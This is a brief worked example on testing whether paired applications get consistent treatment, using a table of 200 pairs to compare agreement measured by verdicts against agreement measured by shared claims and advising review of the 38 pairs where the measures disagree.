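Suppose a tester runs 200 pairs that should get the same treatment, with these results.

| | Replies share most claims | Replies share few claims |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 150 | 30 |
| Different verdicts | 8 | 12 |

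Twenty pairs fail when judged by verdicts alone, and 42 fail when judged by claims alone. The two measures disagree about 38 pairs. In 30 of these, both applicants got the same decision but different information, which matters if only one learned about the right to appeal. In the other 8, the replies were nearly the same apart from the decision. The tester should read those 38 pairs before deciding whether either measure needs changing, and should compare all the counts with those from 200 pairs of identical letters.
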